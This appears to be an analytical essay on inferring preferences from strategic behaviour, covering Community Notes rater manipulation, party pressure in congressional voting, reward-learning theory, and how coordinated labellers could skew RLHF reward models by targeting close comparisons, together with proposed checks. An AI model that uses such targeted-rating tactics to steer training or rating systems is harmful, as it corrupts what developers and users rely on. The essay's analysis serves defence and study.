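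Suppose μ and leniency add up to 0.2, and raters are at −0.5 on the left and 0.5 on the right. A note with i_n = 0.5 and no slant (f_n = 0) gets a predicted rating of 0.7 from both sides. A note with i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.8 gets 0.7 from the right and −0.1 from the left. The right likes both notes equally, but only the first is published. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, report that the fitting procedure also penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n. The procedure therefore tends to attribute a note's support to slant when that support could be partisan.

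This makes it hard for one faction to push a note through by numbers alone. But X publishes the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so a group can study how to make its support look broader than it is. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, used real data up to January 2025 to calculate how many extra ratings this would take. Among recent notes with below-median scores, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten coordinated ratings to cross the threshold. More cautious assumptions about the group's abilities lowered the figure to 7.0%. Fewer than ten ratings were not enough for any note that the system had scored as clearly unhelpful.

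The calculation covers only the core formula and holds everyone else's ratings fixed. X also looks for accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways, and a bad note that becomes visible attracts new ratings that may cause it to be hidden again. X has since added another safeguard that recalculates each score using only ratings X requested from contributors, who can't choose which notes they are asked about. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden.

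Groups can also use their ratings to hide accurate notes. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings by 10,750 raters, some of whom marked down every note they recognised as helpful. The code drops raters who disagree with the final verdicts too often. This worked well while the raters marking down helpful notes were few, but at about 12% of the total they began to shift the verdicts, so the code no longer dropped them. From then on, the system published no helpful notes.

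Raters who attacked only notes with one political slant had to make up about 20% of all raters, perhaps because each of them misrated fewer notes. At that share, they suppressed every helpful note with that slant without affecting the others. When honest raters were polarised or preferred certain kinds of note, attackers making up as little as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the notes they targeted. As far as the published description shows, these simulations used none of X's newer safeguards against coordination, and many helpful notes went unpublished even when all raters were honest. The existence of a tipping point is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

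Five per cent of raters would be a large group, some 58,000 of the roughly 1.15 million in the data that Truong and colleagues used. But the average note has only about 71 ratings, and users choose which notes to rate, so ten people, a negligible share of the platform, can make up a large share of one note's raters.

A group of users seems to have worked together during the 2024 British election to remove corrections from Conservative accounts, according to Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*. An unusually high share of visible notes disappeared from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts linked to the party. Indicator couldn't establish who was behind the effort.

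### When rare strategic choices cancel out

The effect of a single switched vote on a member's estimated position follows from the logistic formula. At the best-fitting x, the sum of β(y − P) over all her votes is zero, where y is 1 for a yea and 0 for a nay, and P is the predicted probability of a yea. Switching one vote changes that sum by the size of its slope, and x has to move until the sum is zero again. If the cutpoints and slopes stay fixed, it moves by roughly

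|β| / Σ β²P(1 − P),

where the β on top belongs to the switched vote and the sum runs over all her votes.

P(1 − P) is largest when a member's vote is most uncertain and close to zero when it is nearly certain. This is why the same few protest votes shift the estimated position of a member at the end of the scale much further than that of one near the middle. In a polarised chamber, nearly every vote is close to certain for members at the ends. This may be why the standard scores were most reliable in the decades after the Second World War, when party lines were looser, and have become less reliable since the 1980s.

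The formula also shows when the distortion will shrink over time. If a member protests five times and then stops, the sum keeps growing and the five protests matter less and less. If she keeps protesting on a constant share of votes, the distortion persists. Lewis expected Ocasio-Cortez's estimated position to move back to the left, which was reasonable if her protests were over, but she went on protesting.

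If everyone protests at the same rate, the members stay in the right order. For example, with all slopes equal to 1, a member who would sincerely vote yea 98% of the time is 2.5 away from one who would do so 80% of the time. If each turns 1% of her yeas into protest nays, that distance shrinks to 2.1. The order can change when some members protest more than others, as happens in both Congress and the House of Commons. Departures from sincere voting in opposite directions can leave a party's average unchanged while misplacing its individual members.

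In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a few strategic choices can distort the estimated size of a preference when labellers nearly all agree, and its direction when they are closely split. How much this matters depends on whether developers need the size or only the direction. If 98 of 100 labellers honestly prefer one answer, five reversed choices cut the reward gap by a third but leave that answer well ahead. If the honest split is 52 to 48, five reversed choices move the gap by only 0.2, from 0.08 to −0.12, but change which answer wins.

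All of this assumes that people don't target their strategic choices. People who understand the learner can concentrate on cases where a few choices matter most, such as a note just below the threshold or a close comparison with few labels. The average share of strategic choices in the data is then a poor guide to the harm they can do. Developers have some protection when they assign comparisons to labellers at random, but less when they learn from ratings that users volunteer, because a group of users can concentrate on a single topic while a labeller can't pick her targets. Developers could adopt X's safeguard by fitting the reward model once to all the ratings and once to only the assigned ones, then examining any answers whose scores differ.

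## Whether preferences and strategy can be told apart from actions alone

Suppose the median Democrat in a legislature has an ideal point of −1, the median Republican has one of 1, and party leaders apply no pressure. In a second legislature the medians are −0.6 and 0.6, but leaders always push Democrats 0.4 to the left and Republicans 0.4 to the right. Both legislatures produce the same pattern of votes. A researcher with only the roll calls would put the medians 2 apart in each, although party pressure accounts for 40% of that distance in the second. In Clinton's formula x* = x + p, the researcher can estimate x*, the position a member votes from, but can't separate the member's own ideal point x from the party pressure p.

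When different mixes of preferences and strategy would produce the same actions, the preferences are not identified, meaning that even unlimited data on actions wouldn't single out the true ones. Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2018), in *Unbundling Polarization*, credit Krehbiel with noticing how this affects studies of Congress. Members of a party tend to agree anyway, so they may vote together without any party discipline. A measure based on party unity would therefore make parties look strongest when their members agree most, which is when leaders have least need to press them.

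### Any behaviour fits any preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner is like a choice model without random errors. They also assume that the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

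Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

For example, suppose a member votes for every welfare bill and against every tax cut. All of these explanations fit her record perfectly:

| What she values | How she chooses |
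|---|---|
| Generous welfare and the taxes to pay for it | She votes for what she values |
| Nothing | She votes this way out of habit |
| Casting these very votes | She takes the larger immediate reward |
| Avoiding these very votes | She takes the smaller immediate reward |
| Low taxes and a small state | She votes as her leaders tell her |

The three middle rows correspond to pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any behaviour. They were thinking of irrational people, but their theorem allows any rule as a planner, so it also covers party pressure and other strategic motives, as in the last row.

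A machine that acts on the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. Suppose it must choose between two actions and knows only that one is worth 1 to the person and the other −1. Tossing a coin has an expected value of 0, halfway between the best and worst results, and no other rule guarantees more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that extends this to longer tasks. Whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

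When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the member's behaviour takes 10,000 bits. A slightly longer program can run that pair, read off how she behaves, and store the result as a habit with no reward function behind it. If the extra instructions take 50 bits, the habit explanation needs at most 10,050 bits. The same method works for the two rows below it, so all three explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest possible one.

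They also show that any pair of planner and reward function has an opposite of about the same length. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back, the behaviour stays the same. Similarly, an engineer can write down costs and minimise them or write down rewards and maximise them, and neither program needs to be noticeably longer. But a machine that mistook the costs for rewards would pursue whatever the person most wanted to avoid.

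An explanation that is "nearly as simple" can still be far less probable. In the usual formal version of the preference for simplicity, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so 50 extra bits make it about 10¹⁵ times less probable. If the true pair were the simplest, the rule could still favour it overwhelmingly over the habit. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that the true pair is well above the minimum length. They call this a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments.

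Part of that argument is that a full account of someone's irrationality has to be very detailed. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected the amount those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and state how strong it is in each person. They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, so any one account includes choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

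This means the true pair is probably complicated, but so is the behaviour. If people act from wants that they pursue imperfectly, describing the wants and the imperfections might be the shortest way to describe what they do. The argument from opposites seems harder to answer, because a pair and its opposite differ by so few bits that the choice of programming language could decide which is shorter.

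Yet people judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that a learner needs some of them too because it can't derive them from observation.

### How much a learner has to assume

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to make few assumptions and have a learner infer both a person's planner and her rewards from data. One of their examples is a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline. Someone who knows that people underestimate how long work takes wouldn't conclude that she wanted to miss it, but a learner without that knowledge might.

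One approach first assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out a different planner for each task, but someone who maximises a reward would still act the same as someone who minimises its negative. The approach therefore also assumes either that the person is close to optimal, or that the learner already knows the person's rewards in some tasks and can study how she plans there.

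Shah and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated agents moving around a grid. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned how each agent planned, and the learner then used the network to infer rewards. This could work better than assuming the wrong planner. But the network only approximated planning, and its errors harmed reward inference far more than learning the biases helped it. Modest assumptions may therefore be enough in principle, although they brought little practical benefit in this experiment.

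Strategic choices are more likely than ordinary biases to violate these assumptions. Developers could ask labellers to pretend that they like short answers, and study how they choose when their aim is known. But labellers who are pretending have no stake in the finished model, so they may not exaggerate as they would if they really wanted short answers. The learner would then have learned how people choose when they are sincere, and would use that to interpret strategic choices.

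Some departures from the assumed choice model do little harm. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derived exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the learner draws false conclusions about the reward. The kind of departure matters. Suppose a person values one option 1 more than another and her reliability β is 2, but the learner assumes that β is 1. The learner infers a gap of 2, which is too large but still ranks the options correctly. If party pressure also subtracts 3 from the exponent, the learner infers a gap of −1 and gets her ranking backwards.

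### Asking members before leaders press them

Canen and colleagues separate ideal points from party pressure by using whip counts as well as votes. Before an important vote in the House of Representatives, party whips may privately ask members whether they intend to support the bill, and leaders use these counts to judge whether it can pass. Members answer before the leaders have pressed them, so a vote that differs from a member's answer is evidence of pressure.

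The study uses 340 bills with whip counts from 1977 to 1986, of which 238 match a later floor vote. On the majority party's bills with both records, about 160 members sided with the leadership at the whip count, and 218, the minimum for a majority of the full House, did so on the floor.

In the model, each member has a lasting ideal point, x. On any bill, random shocks move her position away from x. Some shocks are personal and others affect the whole chamber, and new ones occur between the whip count and the vote.

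A whip earns a reward for every member under his charge who votes with the party. He can shift a member's position by an amount y, at a cost c(y) that rises with y. The largest shift he is willing to make, y_max, is the one whose cost equals his reward:

c(y_max) = the reward for one vote.

Suppose the cutpoint is 0, the leaders want the right-hand option, and the most the whip will shift any member, y_max, is 0.4. A member whose position on this bill is 0.2 votes with the leaders without being pressed. The whip shifts a member at −0.1 by 0.1 and a member at −0.3 by 0.3, which makes each just indifferent, and by assumption indifferent members vote with the party. He leaves a member at −0.5 alone because winning her vote would take more effort than it is worth to him. Leaders therefore press only members on the wrong side of the cutpoint and within 0.4 of it. This moves the party's cutpoint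 to −0.4, as in models that give each party its own cutpoint.

For a bill on which yea is the left-hand option, the two probabilities are

P(yes at the whip count) = Φ(α₁ − x)

P(yea on the floor) = Φ((α₂ − x ± y_max)/√2).

Here Φ is the S-shaped curve for normally distributed shocks, and α₁ and α₂ are the cutpoints after the shocks that affect everyone. The sign before y_max is positive when the leaders want a yea and negative when they want a nay. The √2 appears because each member has had two personal shocks by the time she votes. If both cutpoints are 0, a Democrat at 0.5 has a 31% chance of answering yes at the whip count. With a y_max of 0.6 in favour of the bill, her chance of voting yea on the floor is 53%, compared with 36% without that pressure.

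The first formula does not contain y_max, so the whip counts fix members' ideal points relative to one another. The average change between the count and the vote then gives y_max, as long as chamber-wide shocks average zero. Otherwise, a general drift of opinion towards the leaders' side would look like pressure.

Votes on which the parties' leaders agree provide a second source of information. The two parties' cutpoints differ by the sum of their y_max values when the leaders press in opposite directions, and by the difference between those values when they press in the same direction. If the sum is 1 and the difference is 0.2, one party's y_max is 0.6 and the other's is 0.4.

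Canen and colleagues found that parties accounted for about 40% of the polarisation in voting. The share was 34% in the Congress elected in 1978 and 44% in the one elected in 1984. Over that period, members' own views moved apart and party discipline grew. When the researchers removed pressure from their model, its ideal points were nearly the same as the standard NOMINATE-type scores. The full model therefore puts the parties closer together than those scores do because it includes party pressure, not because of some other difference in method.

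They also estimated how particular bills would have fared without pressure. An increase in the debt limit in the late 1970s would have lost about 35 yeas and failed, but support for a ban on aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua would have risen. The cutpoint on the Contra bill lay to the right of both party medians, so leaders could press many Republicans to vote nay, while few Democrats needed pressing to vote yea. These estimates hold the text of each bill fixed. Leaders who couldn't discipline their members might have proposed something else, although a debt-limit bill has little text to change.

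### Whether members tell their whips the truth

All this depends on members answering the whip count honestly. Canen and colleagues argue that members deal with their leaders too often to deceive them systematically, and that whips know their members and districts well. Leaders also keep conducting the counts, which would be a waste of effort if the answers were worthless. In the formal model, one member's answer is too small a part of the total to affect the outcome, and her whip learns her true position before pressing her, so she gains nothing by lying.

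A member might say no because she hopes for a favour in return for switching to yes. Enough answers like that would make the pressure look stronger than it was. The pressure could also look weaker than it was if members expect trouble from their leaders and say yes from the start, because the model would count their obedience as a preference. Leaders' willingness to devote resources to whip counts shows that the answers are informative, but not that they are free of either bias.

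The model correctly predicts 85.5% of roll-call votes but only 63% of answers to whip counts. Canen and colleagues attribute this gap to the much larger number of floor votes, which dominate the fitting. Still, the separation between x and p relies heavily on the whip-count answers, which the model predicts less well, so I trust the finding of substantial party pressure more than the exact 40%.

Whip counts don't help identify protest votes either. A member who plans to vote nay in protest will probably tell her whip, and her answer will then match her vote. An outside check such as campaign donations is therefore more useful for placing someone like Ocasio-Cortez ideologically.

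In *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020) extended the analysis to 1927–2018, using a model with several policy dimensions. They found that leaders' influence had grown, particularly since the 1970s, and that party discipline accounted for around 65% of the polarisation in roll-call voting in 2018. Whip counts are less complete outside the decade of the earlier study, so the longer analysis has to rely more on assumptions about how parties behave.

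The legislature with medians at −0.6 and 0.6 shows how assumptions could help separate preferences from strategy. When its leaders press in opposite directions, the medians appear at −1 and 1, a distance of 2. Suppose that on some bills both parties' leaders press to the right instead. The medians then appear at −0.2 and 1, a distance of 1.2. The distance has shrunk by 0.8, which is twice the pressure on Democrats, so the researcher can recover the 0.4 from the votes if she knows which way the leaders pressed on each bill and assumes that they pressed equally hard every time.

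### Votes that leave no record

Party leaders also influence which votes take place. Canen and colleagues estimate that of every 100 issues the majority party could have taken up, its leaders left 7 alone because a change wasn't worth the trouble. They sent 86 straight to the floor and held whip counts on the other 7, then dropped 2 of those. About 9 in 100 therefore produced no roll call. Nobody can observe the issues leaders never raised, so that part of the estimate depends on assuming that the positions of existing policies follow a bell curve.

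Leaders are more likely to drop a bill when the whip count goes badly, so the missing votes aren't a random sample. They may be the votes that would have shown where members of their own party disagree.

Even when a vote takes place, it may not be recorded unless someone asks. The US Constitution requires each chamber of Congress to record how each member voted if a fifth of those present ask for it. Suppose a party is united on 60 questions and divided on 40, and its leaders arrange roll calls on only the first 60. The published record will show a perfectly united party, which a researcher could wrongly attribute to shared views or strict discipline. A correct model of how members vote wouldn't fix this error, because the leaders acted strategically in choosing which votes to record.

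### Choosing what to observe

A learner that can change the situation has an advantage over one that only watches. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. They prove that a leader who keeps one policy fixed may be unable to learn the follower's rewards well enough to choose a good policy, however many responses it sees.

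An example adapted from their proof involves rangers in a park with a northern and a southern half. A tour guide likes to be near the rangers, so she gets 0.75 if she is in the same half as they are and 0.25 if she isn't. A poacher gets 0.25 in the same half as the rangers and 0.75 in the other. If the rangers patrol each half equally often, each half is worth 0.5 on average to both the guide and the poacher. Each of them goes north half the time, so even a million days of records wouldn't show whether the rangers were watching the guide or the poacher.

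Suppose the rangers patrol only the north. With noisily rational choices and a reliability of 4, the guide goes north 88% of the time and the poacher 12%. A few days of observation would probably be enough to tell them apart. The difference matters if the rangers want to draw the visitor north, perhaps because they have a camera there. They should patrol the north for a guide and the south for a poacher, and if they guess wrong, their success rate falls from 88% to 12%.

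Bergerault and colleagues turn this into a method. After a warm-up period, the leader repeatedly chooses the policy it expects to draw the most informative response from the follower, given its current estimate of the follower's rewards. The leader's loss from using estimated rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of interactions after the warm-up, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest cases. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method roughly matched or beat the alternatives, including some that learned from players who had already solved the game.

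The follower in these games responds to the current policy and doesn't try to mislead the leader. A real poacher who suspected a test might follow the rangers around for a week and return to poaching when they relaxed. A customer has the same incentive to refuse a good price so that the shop will offer a better one. Varying the policy can reveal what a person wants in the game as modelled, but if she also cares about what the leader will infer, the leader's model of the game is wrong.

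### People who don't yet know what they want

Someone may also choose badly because she is still finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries many genres before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. A system that treated her early choices as settled preferences would wrongly infer that she likes every genre she tried.

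They first assume only that her average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero as she learns. A learner can then find her favourite by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. Its total loss is at most slightly greater than hers. But it can't work out how much she likes the alternatives. If she watches only thrillers, the record would be the same whether she finds comedies almost as good or unbearable.

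An observer can infer more about her preferences if her choices become noisily rational as she learns. Suppose her reliability is 1 and she eventually chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. The reward gap between thrillers and documentaries is then ln(60/10), or 1.79. The gap can be measured because she occasionally chooses documentaries, just as distances between legislators can be measured because of stray votes.

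The distortion from the viewer's early experiments fades as she watches more films. If she watches 30 films of each kind before she stops experimenting, the estimated reward gap is 1.56 after another 900 films and 1.77 after another 9,000. The distortion doesn't fade if she keeps making strategic choices at a constant rate. The calculation also requires the learner to know how reliable the viewer is, because a more reliable viewer with smaller reward gaps would choose the same films.

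Some people never form a settled preference on the question they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed how people described their own values. They also cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. In such cases, there may be no fixed preference for a better model of strategy to uncover.

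The same difficulty can arise when labellers compare two answers on a subject they have never thought about. Suppose they all pick whichever answer they see first, and answer A comes first 70% of the time. The fitted model gives A a reward advantage of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, although nobody prefers it. Randomising the order removes the advantage, but the resulting 50–50 split looks the same as if half the labellers firmly preferred A and half firmly preferred B.

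Asking the same labellers again with the order reversed would separate these two cases. People with firm views would mostly choose the same answer twice, while those who pick whichever answer comes first would switch. A labeller who was steering the model towards short answers would also choose consistently, so repeating the question would show that she had a settled aim, but not whether it was her sincere preference.
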